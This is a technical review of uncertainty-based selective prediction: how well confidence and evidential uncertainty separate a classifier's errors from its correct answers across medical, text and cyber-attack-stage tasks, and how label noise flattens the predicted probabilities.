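Three recent studies report accuracy before and after withholding a small share of answers. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) covers brain tumours in MRI scans, *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* covers skin lesions, and *GCUL* (Fan, Zhang and Chen, 2026) covers emotions in text. The last column is calculated from the others. If the uncertainty score were unrelated to errors, the share of errors withheld would equal the share of answers withheld.

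| Task | Answers withheld | Error rate before | Error rate after | Share of errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 5% | 3.6–3.8% | 2.0% | About half |
| Skin lesions | 10% | 7.6% | 4.9% | 42% |
| Skin lesions | 20% | 7.6% | 1.8% | 81% |
| Emotions in text | Under 9% | 10.6% | 5.0% | 53–57% |

Fan and colleagues' method gathers misclassified and ambiguous sentences into a separate region and relabels them. The text result therefore doesn't test ranking alone, because some of the gain may come from the changed training. On GoEmotion, one of their datasets, all the baseline methods failed.

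Uncertainty separates errors from correct predictions much less well in some medical tasks. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the most uncertain third of cases contained 60% of the errors, so a clinic that sent all of those cases to a specialist would still miss the other 40%. For glaucoma, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a system that could answer 58.9% of cases at an error rate of 5%. The share it could answer depended on both the model and the uncertainty score.

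The same method can also do well on one collection of images and poorly on another. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) studies screening for eye damage from diabetes. On APTOS, a collection of retinal photographs, withholding the 73 most uncertain of 366 cases left no missed cases among the accepted answers. On another collection, DDR, withholding about 20% cut missed cases from 129 to 72, while random withholding would have left about 103. When a model trained on APTOS was applied to DDR, 519 missed cases remained among the accepted answers with the same share withheld. Recalibrating would not have solved this, because the ranking itself was weak.

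Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) ran the most convincing medical test in *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*. They trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. They set the uncertainty threshold using only the training data, then applied it to slides from elsewhere, so the results weren't inflated by choosing a threshold to fit the test slides. On one outside collection, accuracy was 85.3% for all patients and 97.5% for those with low uncertainty. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, the figures were 94.1% and 100%.

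AUROC is much lower on sentence difficulty, the task that Khallaf and Sharoff studied, than on the older text tasks. Isolation forest, which measures how easily an input can be split off from the training data, was often the best or close to the best score for ranking errors, but its AUROC was only about 0.73 for Arabic, 0.74 for Russian and 0.67 for Hindi. Withholding uncertain predictions also helped less, and less consistently, on texts from a new source or in a new language.

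### Why errors cluster among uncertain answers

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is where two regions meet. At the boundary, the two leading classes have equal probability. With two classes, if the raw score of the predicted class exceeds the other by d, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Confidence is 50% at d = 0, 88% at d = 2 and 98% at d = 4, so it measures how far an input is from the boundary, in units of raw score.

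Errors are more common near the boundary for two reasons. Many inputs there are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would often be wrong. The learned boundary is also never in exactly the right place, because the network was trained on limited data, and a small displacement changes the prediction only for inputs close to the boundary.

The mistakes in *ShiftGuard* fit this account. The two most common were dogs classified as cats (67 images) and cats classified as dogs (66). The network recognised 97.1% of cars but only 83.7% of cats.

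Dolezal and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They used an image generator to make slides halfway between the two cancer types and added them to the training data with random labels. The resulting networks made high-confidence predictions for at most 0.8% of these synthetic slides, compared with 71–93% of real ones. This shows that a network can learn that a region is ambiguous when the training data has conflicting labels there. It is weaker evidence that a network can recognize ambiguous inputs of a kind absent from its training data.

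Their real slides also show that distance from the boundary only partly explains low confidence. Pathologists examined groups of low-confidence image tiles. One group, near the boundary, mostly showed ambiguous-looking tumour. Another group, far from the boundary, contained mostly healthy tissue, with almost no tumour to classify.

### Why the separation is never complete

Even a score that gives the exact chance of an error can't separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Suppose half of a classifier's answers have a 10% chance of being wrong, the other half have a 40% chance, and each answer's score equals its chance. Of 1,000 answers, 50 in the first half and 200 in the second will be wrong. The AUROC is only 0.70, because 300 correct answers have the same high uncertainty as 200 of the errors, and the other 50 errors have the same low uncertainty as the other 450 correct answers.

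If 90% of the answers instead have a 1% chance of being wrong and 10% have a 40% chance, the AUROC rises to 0.88, although the score is no more accurate than before. This helps to explain why the AUROC is high on easy datasets such as MNIST, where most inputs are clear and the errors come largely from a small group of hard ones.

Real networks also make errors far from the boundary, with high confidence. Some of these only look like errors because the test label is wrong, as with several of the confident CIFAR-10 errors that Traub and colleagues examined. Others are real, such as the cancer that the Dutch mammography filter let through. Wrong labels are also unlikely to explain why EfficientNet-V2-XL failed to reach 95% on ImageNet, since a vision transformer reached 99% on nearly half of the same test set.

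One cause is that confidence reduces everything the network has computed about an input to one number. Shin and Kim point out that in a vision transformer with 768 internal features, a small change in the features affects confidence, to a first approximation, only through its component in one of 768 directions. An ordinary cat and a strange object with some catlike features can therefore be classified with the same confidence, even if an earlier part of the network represents them very differently.

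Rare classes can cause a more systematic failure. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) studied models that predict which conditions intensive-care patients have, and found that withholding uncertain predictions could make performance substantially worse. Correct predictions often had high uncertainty and wrong ones low uncertainty, especially for conditions with few examples.

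For example, suppose a model gives most patients a 5% probability of some rare condition. If a patient who has it gets 5%, the model wrongly answers "no" with 95% confidence. If another patient who has it gets 55%, the model correctly answers "yes" with 55% confidence. The filter keeps the wrong answer and withholds the correct one. Averages over all conditions can hide this problem because they consist mostly of confident, correct "no" answers for healthy patients.

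### What counts as a normal AUROC

With ordinary test data and clean labels, plain confidence on image tasks usually has an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.95. The extremes among the studies above are 0.77, for the worst ImageNet network, and 0.98, for a vision transformer on lymph-node tissue. Hendrycks and Gimpel's text tasks run from 0.82 to 0.96, and sentence difficulty falls below that. (People rating their own answers typically score between 0.6 and 0.75, according to Galil and colleagues, though on different tasks.)

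An AUROC of 0.80 could mean a serious loss on CIFAR-10 or be unremarkable for an ImageNet network. The AUROC can also fall without any corrupted labels. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments with convolutional networks, testing on subgroups absent from training cut it from 0.94 to 0.78 on one photograph dataset and from 0.89 to 0.71 on lymph-node tissue. An experiment on label noise therefore needs a clean-label baseline from the same type of network, dataset and test images.

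Even the number format can affect the AUROC. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so very high confidences can round to exactly 1 and become tied. For the same vision transformer making the same predictions on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers.

Papers should report accuracy alongside AUROC because changing how a network is trained also changes which answers are wrong. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than averaged dropout confidence (0.889 against 0.875), but its classifier was less accurate (73.3% against 75.5%). Dropout also had a lower selective risk averaged over all coverages (6.7% against 7.3%). Similarly, training on noisy labels could add many errors that are easy to detect, in which case AUROC would hardly fall even though the predictions had become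 much worse.

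## An attack-stage classifier whose label inputs are corrupted

Gaudenzi and colleagues trained one network to infer the stage of an attack and tested it on clean and corrupted versions of its input, with the clean test as the baseline. Defenders need to know the stage because the right response depends on it. Acting too early may lead the intruder to change tactics, but the damage grows if defenders wait too long.

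The intruder is a software agent in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of network attacks. It starts at one machine and can move to any other. In each run, the simulator randomly picks one machine to hold a credential and another to be the target, such as a server or database. An intrusion prevention system blocks the intruder from entering the target without the credential. The attack therefore has three stages: the intruder is still looking for the credential, has found it, or has reached the target.

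The classifier takes 30 observation features and two label bits per time step, and it processes several consecutive steps together. The observations describe which conditions for exploiting the computer network's vulnerabilities currently hold. The first label bit indicates whether the intruder has acquired the credential, and the second indicates whether it has reached the target. Gaudenzi and colleagues added no errors to the recorded stages they used for training.

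In a real system, software would have to derive the label bits from logs. *Towards Cyber Resilience against APTs* (Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues) models the 2022 Uber breach in the same way. The intruders had a contractor's login, found a script containing passwords for privileged accounts, and used those passwords to enter the system that manages such accounts. The first label bit would come from logs showing that someone had run or opened the script. A language model might read those logs, and if it misread them, the bit would be wrong.

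### From evidence to uncertainty

The classifier uses evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). An ordinary network outputs one list of class probabilities. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero but not negative. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Add one to the evidence for each class: α_k = e_k + 1.
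2. Add up the results to get the total strength, S.
3. Divide each α_k by S to get the probability of class k.
4. Divide the number of classes, K, by S to get the uncertainty, u = K/S.

The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. With no evidence, every α is 1 and all lists are equally likely. As evidence accumulates, the distribution concentrates around the list from step 3, and u falls from 1 towards 0.

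Here are three invented predictions for the three attack stages:

| Evidence | α | S | Probabilities | u = K/S | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 2, 1 | 25, 3, 2 | 30 | 0.83, 0.10, 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.37, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 13, 13, 1 | 14, 14, 2 | 30 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.29 |

The first prediction has plenty of evidence, nearly all for one stage. The second has almost none, so its probabilities are close to equal and its uncertainty, u, is close to 1. The third has as much evidence as the first, so its u is also 0.10, but the evidence is split between two stages and the predicted stage has only a 47% chance of being right. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes balance from uncertainty, since a prediction can be certain or uncertain whether it favours one class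 or is balanced. A filter on u would keep the third prediction, while a filter on entropy might withhold it. Gaudenzi and colleagues describe both scores but do not specify which one they plotted.

In the 2018 method, training rewards evidence for the recorded class, and a penalty pushes evidence for the other classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues found that accuracy on the accepted predictions rose to 100% as they lowered the threshold on u.

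Gaudenzi and colleagues adapted a later version, which Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues published in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (2020). In this version, each output of the network learns to distinguish real inputs of one class from artificial inputs that belong to no class. If both kinds are equally common in training, the ideal odds that an input x is real are the ratio of the two densities, and the network uses these odds as its evidence:

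e_k = P_k(x) / P_out(x)

P_k(x) is how common the input is in class k, and P_out(x) is how common it is among the artificial inputs. So an input that is 24 times as common in the first stage as among the artificial inputs gets evidence of 24 for that stage. Sensoy and colleagues made their artificial images with a generative network. Gaudenzi and colleagues instead took real inputs and flipped each bit with a probability of 40%. At that rate, ordinary classifiers did about as badly as random guessing.

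Putting this ratio into u = K/S gives

u = P_out(x) / [P_out(x) + P_avg(x)]

where P_avg is the average of P_k over the classes. With ideal training, and ignoring the penalty term, u is the probability that an input is artificial when half of all inputs are. It is not the probability that the predicted stage is wrong. The two can rise together, because a network often makes mistakes on unusual inputs. But a corrupted input that looks like a real one will have a low u even if the prediction is wrong.

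### What happened when bits flipped

Gaudenzi and colleagues tested the network with 0%, 20% and 40% of bits flipped. On clean inputs, correct predictions had low uncertainty and wrong ones had higher uncertainty, so a filter would have been useful. As noise in the label bits increased, the two uncertainty distributions converged. Noise in the observations instead raised uncertainty, and the network consistently identified the corrupted inputs as unlike its training data.

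If correct predictions become as uncertain as wrong ones, the filter withholds nearly everything, which loses many correct predictions but is fairly safe. The filter lets wrong predictions through when they become as certain as correct ones. Gaudenzi and colleagues describe this second problem, in which some inputs with flipped label bits still resembled common clean ones and their uncertainty stayed low.

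It is not entirely clear which bits they flipped for each plot. In the method they describe, label and observation bits all flip at the same rate, but they discuss the two kinds of noise separately in the results.

### Why the network misses a flipped label bit

Gaudenzi and colleagues used the SHAP method to estimate how much each input feature contributed to the network's predictions. The network relied heavily on the first label bit and much less on the second, a difference they attribute to the unequal numbers of examples of the three stages.

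Suppose an intruder has just acquired the credential, so the label bits should be 1 and 0. If the first bit flips, they become 0 and 0, the same as when an intruder has found nothing. Unless the observations or the other time steps contradict this, the input looks like an ordinary example of the first stage. The network then predicts the first stage with plenty of evidence and low uncertainty, and the defenders don't learn that someone has stolen a credential.

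Random flips are much easier to notice in the observations than in the labels because there are 30 observation bits and only two label bits. At a 20% flip rate, both label bits survive unchanged in 64% of time steps. All 30 observation bits survive in only about one step in 800, and on average six of them flip. A corrupted label pair will often match a familiar one because only four combinations are possible, whereas the observations have about a billion, most of which presumably never occur in clean data.

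The training method may have made this worse. The artificial inputs had flipped observations as well as flipped label bits, and at a 40% flip rate, more than 99% of these inputs would have at least five of their 30 observations flipped. The network could therefore recognise artificial inputs from the observations alone, without learning which label bits were inconsistent with otherwise normal observations.

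A better uncertainty score would not fully solve the problem, because a corrupted input can be identical to a genuine one, and any score computed from the input would then be the same for both. For example, suppose the observations fit the first two stages equally well and the first label bit is 0. If that bit is wrong 20% of the time, the best prediction is the first stage, with 80% confidence. That confidence is the same whether the bit is right or wrong, so the AUROC among these inputs would be 0.5.

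### Accuracy below chance

With heavy noise, the network's accuracy was below the one in three expected from random guessing among three stages. Gaudenzi and colleagues attribute this to the unequal class sizes, which biased the network towards the third stage, which had the fewest training examples.

The results for one of their comparison models, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), suggest how unequal the class sizes were. Its accuracy was 57.95% and its precision was 33.58%. The precision is the square of the accuracy, as happens when a model gives the same answer every time and precision is averaged over the classes, weighted by size. The most common stage therefore probably makes up 58% of the test data. That leaves at most 21% for the rarest stage, so a classifier that always predicted it would be right at most 21% of the time.

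It is odd that noise would push predictions towards a rare class. One possible reason is that the second label bit is almost always 0 in clean data, so a flip usually changes it to 1, and a 1 normally means the intruder has reached the target. The bit's low average importance doesn't rule this out, since a bit that is rarely 1 can matter a great deal when it is and still have a low average.

The below-chance result disappeared when Gaudenzi and colleagues balanced the classes, but they had too little data to investigate further, so it is unclear whether balancing would also have kept the uncertainties of right and wrong predictions distinct. Gradient boosting, the ordinary classifier they chose for comparison, was 82.6% accurate on clean data but lost even more accuracy when noise was added. They think this is because it relied more on the label bits.

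### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that the uncertainty distributions for correct and wrong predictions converged is a set of plots, with no AUROC or risk–coverage curve. As with rescaled scores, the distributions could have converged without changing how the predictions rank by uncertainty. The explanation makes a real loss of separation likely, because a wrong prediction on a familiar-looking input should rank among the certain ones. But the plots don't show how large the loss was, or how many errors a filter would still have caught at 20% noise.

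The results may also depend on the training run. Gaudenzi and colleagues leave runs with different random seeds and a wider range of attack scenarios to future work. Their workshop version, published in January 2026, reports the same results and plans.

The rise in uncertainty under observation noise does little to show that the network would recognise a new kind of attack. Gaudenzi and colleagues trained it to assign little evidence to inputs with 40% of their bits flipped, and the hardest test used the same kind of corruption at the same rate, so good performance there shows that the training worked. They nonetheless present the method as needing no explicit out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike the normal training data.

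They also tuned the training settings to minimise uncertainty on clean validation data. This rewards low uncertainty on wrong predictions as well as correct ones, so it doesn't favour settings that separate the two. Tuning for the AUROC on the same data would have suited a filter better.

### Criticism of evidential uncertainty

Researchers disagree about whether the uncertainty from evidential networks means anything, even when nobody has corrupted the inputs. Model uncertainty should shrink as a network learns from more data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that under several common training objectives it does not. The ideal network under these objectives outputs

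α_k = 1 + p_k/λ

where p_k is the true probability of class k for the input and λ is the weight of the penalty term, which the developer chooses. The p_k sum to 1, so the total strength is K + 1/λ for every familiar input. With three classes and λ = 0.01, S is 103 and u is 0.03, whether the network learned from a thousand examples or a million. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on datasets of different sizes, accuracy improved with more data but the measured model uncertainty hardly changed.

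If S is the same for all familiar inputs, then u is too, so u cannot separate right from wrong predictions among them. Any separation must come from the class probabilities, which ordinary confidence and entropy already use.

Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Their proof doesn't cover the density-ratio method that Gaudenzi and colleagues used, but the conclusion fits it well. That method defines u as an estimate of whether an input is artificial, and more data makes P_k/P_out more accurate without making it grow. Unlike in the proof, u can vary among familiar inputs, so it may still catch errors on rare ones.

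Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential uncertainty with a direct measurement. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 training sets generated from the same source and measured how much the predictions varied. Evidential networks gave substantially different ranges, whose width depended on the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, one type of evidential network kept becoming more certain, and its evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The penalty therefore keeps the uncertainty from collapsing to zero, but it also largely determines how much uncertainty remains.

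Gaudenzi and colleagues gave real inputs a weight of 0.65 in training and artificial ones 0.35, which has a similar effect. In the ideal case, this multiplies all the evidence by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. The first prediction in the table above would then have a u of 0.06 instead of 0.10 for the same input. The order of predictions by u would stay the same.

That is also the main defence of the method. Jürgens and colleagues accept that tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs need only relative uncertainty, and think this probably explains why evidential networks do well on them. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, had already called the version for predicting numbers a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but still uses the method, with a penalty and early stopping to keep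 the uncertainty from collapsing.

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the training objective from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations, and shows that adding exactly one to the evidence minimises a theoretical bound on the model's error on new data. This is a better justification for adding one, but it doesn't by itself answer Shen and colleagues' objection, because one of the objectives in their proof also came from variational inference and has the same problem.

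Shen and colleagues found a mistake in part of the criticism, an earlier proof by Bengs and colleagues. The proof took the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. Shen and colleagues' own theorem still supports the conclusion that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This takes more computing, but it ranked errors better than the standard evidential methods, especially on CIFAR-100. The method would not detect a flipped label bit that turns one familiar input into another, because all the networks would have learned to rely on that bit.

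### Why the result does not carry over to training labels

Gaudenzi and colleagues used the same trained network at every noise level, so only its inputs changed. Repairing the label bits would restore the separation seen in the clean test. Wrong training labels change the network but leave its inputs intact, so the explanation here, that a corrupted input resembles a familiar one, doesn't apply to them.

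The result is more relevant to systems that take another program's output as input, such as a diagnostic model that receives a finding extracted from a written report. To study noisy training labels with the same simulator, researchers would have to change the recorded stage in some training examples, leave the observations and label bits unchanged, and measure AUROC on clean test data.

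## How label noise flattens the predicted probabilities

Training moves a classifier's probabilities towards the frequencies of the recorded labels. If 95% of the photographs that look a certain way are labelled "cat", the training loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for them, whether or not the labels are correct. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would therefore learn the noisy frequencies exactly.

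### Uniform noise

Under uniform noise, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the K − 1 other classes. An example can end up with the label k in two ways. Either its true class is k and the label survives, or its true class is something else and the error happens to land on k. Adding the two chances gives

noisy p(k) = (1 − e) × p(k) + [e/(K − 1)] × [1 − p(k)]

and collecting the terms in p(k) gives

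noisy p(k) = [1 − eK/(K − 1)] × p(k) + e/(K − 1)

With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, label noise changes the predicted probability p(k) to 0.556 × p(k) + 0.044. A confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.572 and a confidence of 0.55 becomes 0.350, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.22. Even an input that certainly belongs to its class gets only 0.60. The clearest inputs lose the most confidence, a result also reported in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (Li, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2020), which derives the formula.

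The probabilities keep their order as long as the multiplier is positive, which means e must be below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. The most probable class then stays the most probable, and an input with higher clean confidence than another still has higher confidence. The network makes the same predictions and ranks them the same way, so an ideal filter has the same AUROC and the same accuracy at every coverage, even when 40% of the training labels are wrong.

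The threshold has to change to account for label noise. If withholding an answer is a fifth as bad as giving a wrong one, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.8. The matching threshold on the noisy scale is 0.556 × 0.8 + 0.044 = 0.489. A developer who left it at 0.8 would withhold every answer, since no confidence on the noisy scale can exceed 0.60.

At a noise rate of exactly (K − 1)/K, every input gets the same probabilities and the labels carry no information. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, point out that this happens only at that one rate. Above it, the true class is the least likely label, so the labels carry information again. Much of the information is already lost at lower rates. By their formula, 40% noise removes about two-thirds of the information in each label when there are ten equally common classes.

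Papers define the noise rate in two ways. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the probability that a label is redrawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. Some redrawn labels are therefore correct by chance. Redrawing 40% of the labels makes 36% of all labels wrong with ten classes and 20% with two.

The order by entropy also survives with two classes, but it can change with three or more. Here are two inputs under 40% uniform noise with three classes:

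| Input | Clean probabilities | Clean entropy (bits) | Noisy probabilities | Noisy entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Second | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.06 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 |

With clean labels, a filter on entropy withholds the second input before the first. Noisy labels reverse that order. The reversal is an improvement here, because the first prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong and the second only 25%. But it shows that although uniform noise preserves the ranking by confidence, it can change the ranking by other uncertainty scores, such as entropy.

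### Estimation error matters more when the gap is small

Real networks have limited data, so their probabilities are only estimates. Suppose that correct predictions have confidences centred on 0.95 and wrong ones on 0.55, and that each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or 0.283, so

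AUROC = Φ(gap / 0.283)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. With clean labels the gap is 0.40 and the AUROC is 0.92. At 40% noise the gap is 0.22 and the AUROC is 0.78.

| Uniform noise, 10 classes | Centre for correct predictions | Centre for wrong predictions | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.550 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.500 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
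| 20% | 0.761 | 0.450 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.572 | 0.350 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.383 | 0.250 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.194 | 0.150 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Normally distributed errors can push a confidence above 1, and real confidences don't cluster around two values. The table also holds the estimation error at 0.2 throughout, and whether that is reasonable depends on where the error comes from.

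Some of the error arises because the network treats somewhat different inputs alike and gives them an average of their probabilities. Label noise flattens that average just as it flattens the individual probabilities, so this part of the error shrinks in proportion to the gap. If all of the error were of this kind, the AUROC would stay at 0.92.

Another part comes from chance in which labels the network sees, and noise makes this part worse for clear inputs. A probability estimated by counting the labels of 20 near-identical pictures has a standard deviation of 0.05 if the true frequency is 0.95. If noise lowers that frequency to 0.572, the standard deviation rises to 0.11. Noise has then nearly halved the gap and more than doubled the error on the confident predictions.

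More data reduces the error due to chance. At 40% noise, the standard deviation in the illustration would have to fall from 0.2 to 0.11 to bring the AUROC back to 0.92. If the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, that would take about 3.2 times as many examples.

Peng and Jin's experiments, which concern accuracy and not the ranking, suggest that the amount of data does matter a great deal. They trained image classifiers with half of the labels wrong, and trained each one for longer so that it saw as many correct labels as it would have with clean data. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.0% to 61.7% on CIFAR-100. A vision transformer fell from 64.5% to 45.9% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, it rose from 73.8% to 74.8%, which Peng and Jin attribute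 to the longer training. The amount of data may not be the whole explanation, because the full set also has more classes than the subset, so the wrong labels are divided among more classes.

### When the noise depends on the class

Uniform noise is a special case of class-dependent noise, for which Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) give the general rule in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*. The noisy probability of a label is the sum, over all true classes, of each class's clean probability times the chance that an example of that class is given that label.

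Take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that 30% of class 0 is recorded as class 1, while class 1 is always recorded correctly. Then

noisy p(0) = 0.7 × p(0)

noisy p(1) = p(1) + 0.3 × p(0)

A prediction of class 0 with a clean confidence of 0.95 drops to 0.665. A prediction of class 1 with a clean confidence of 0.80 rises to 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.86. This reverses their order even without estimation error, so the filter withholds the prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong before the one with a 20% chance.

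In a test set with 100 inputs of each kind, the classifier will get about 5 of the first kind and 20 of the second kind wrong. With clean training labels, withholding the less confident half of the predictions leaves an error rate of 5%. With noisy labels, the same filter leaves an error rate of 20%, which is worse than the 12.5% without a filter. The AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.33, which is below chance.

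No class 0 prediction can have a noisy confidence above 0.70, so a class 1 prediction with a clean confidence of just 0.58 outranks a class 0 prediction that is certain to be right. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), who analyse the training loss in *To Smooth or Not?*, also conclude that unequal noise makes a network overconfident about the class with fewer wrong labels and underconfident about the other.

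Some predictions also change class. An input with a clean p(0) of 0.70 has a noisy p(0) of 0.49, so the network predicts class 1 and is wrong 70% of the time. The predicted class changes for every input with a clean p(0) between 0.50 and 0.71. These new errors have low confidence, between 0.50 and 0.65, so a filter may catch many of them.

Label noise preserves the order of the original predictions within each predicted class. It distorts only comparisons between classes, and a developer who knows the transition matrix can undo the distortion.

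*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) tested a simple classifier on a dataset of intensive-care patients with 20% class-dependent label noise. When the classifier withheld 40% of its predictions, its error on the rest was 6.6% lower if it chose which to withhold using a score that accounted for the noise rather than ordinary confidence.

Noise that affects all classes equally can also reverse the order of two predictions' confidences if its rate varies between inputs. With ten classes, a clean confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.57 at a 40% noise rate, while a clean confidence of 0.80 falls only to 0.72 at a 10% rate. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a related result: comparing two classifiers on noisy labels is guaranteed to give the same result as on clean ones, whatever the data, only if the noise is uniform, has the same rate for every input, and stays below (K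 − 1)/K.

Annotators usually make more mistakes on hard inputs than on easy ones, which can widen the gap in confidence between the two groups. If inputs with 0.95 confidence have 10% noise and those with 0.55 have 40%, their confidences become 0.86 and 0.35, and the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.51. But mistakes on hard inputs tend to favour one lookalike class, which makes the wider gap less reassuring. If annotators label most blurry cats as dogs, the network will learn to call them dogs, and it will do so with high confidence if nearly all of them are mislabelled.

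### A decision encoder trained on wrong labels

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured the flattening in a real network. A decision encoder reads a short text and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message, and returns a probability for each option. Khan and Misri trained one called Laya on 2,818 examples written by a language model, after replacing some of the labels with wrong ones. They tested it on 1,065 other examples with unaltered labels. They used uniform noise and "confusable-pair" noise, a class-dependent kind in which the wrong label is always the option that models trained on clean labels most often confuse with the original.

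Mean confidence in this table is the sum of the accuracy and the gap that they report:

| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10% uniform noise | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20% uniform noise | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40% uniform noise | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
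| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

As label noise increased, the network went from overconfident to severely underconfident. At the highest noise rate, confidence fell by 40 points, while accuracy fell by 9. At 10% noise the ECE barely changed, because the network had gone from moderately overconfident to moderately underconfident, and the ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error.

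The formula for uniform noise predicts most of this fall in confidence. It takes the clean mean confidence of 93.5% and, for questions with two to twelve options, gives 84–85% at 10% noise, 75–76% at 20% and 56–59% at 40%. The measured values are two to five points lower. Part of the fall may come from calibration instead of training, because the trainer fits its temperatures on part of the same corrupted data. Khan and Misri note that their experiment can't separate the two causes.

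Raw scores also help explain the change of direction. With clean labels, the loss on a clear example keeps falling as the gap between the top raw score and the others grows. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) notes that this loss reaches its lowest value only at an infinite gap, so the loss never stops pushing the network to become more confident. With label noise, the ideal gap is finite. For ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the ideal probabilities for a perfectly clear example are 0.60 for the correct class and 0.044 for each of the others, which correspond to a gap of ln(0.60/0.044), or about 2.6.

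At a 20% noise rate, confusable-pair noise lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and uniform noise lowered it by 3.4. When all the wrong labels for an option go to one other option, it takes far fewer of them for that option to overtake the correct one. At a 40% rate, confusable-pair noise lowered the accuracy of a simpler classifier, based on word and character counts, by 35 points, and uniform noise lowered it by 20.

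These results don't show whether confidence still separated wrong answers from right ones. Khan and Misri report no AUROC or risk–coverage curve, though they saved the probabilities for every test example, so the AUROC would be easy to calculate. The closest evidence they give comes from sorting the answers that the clean model got right into four groups by that model's confidence. The noisy models started getting the least confident group wrong first. That suggests noise mostly changes predictions that were already close to the decision boundary, but the grouping uses the clean model's confidence, and a filter would have only the noisy model's. Each noisy result also comes from a single training run, and both the training and test examples are synthetic.

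### Label smoothing, a deliberate version of the same flattening

Researchers have directly tested how label smoothing, a common training technique, affects selective prediction. Label smoothing replaces each label with a target that puts a weight of 1 − α on the recorded class, then adds α/K to each of the K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a picture labelled "cat" gets a target of 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each of the other classes.

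On average, label smoothing has the same effect on the training loss as uniform label noise. The usual loss is a sum over classes weighted by the target probabilities, so averaging it over many random label flips gives the same result as computing it once with the average label. Li and colleagues show that smoothing by α matches a noise rate of α(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, 40% noise corresponds to α = 0.44.

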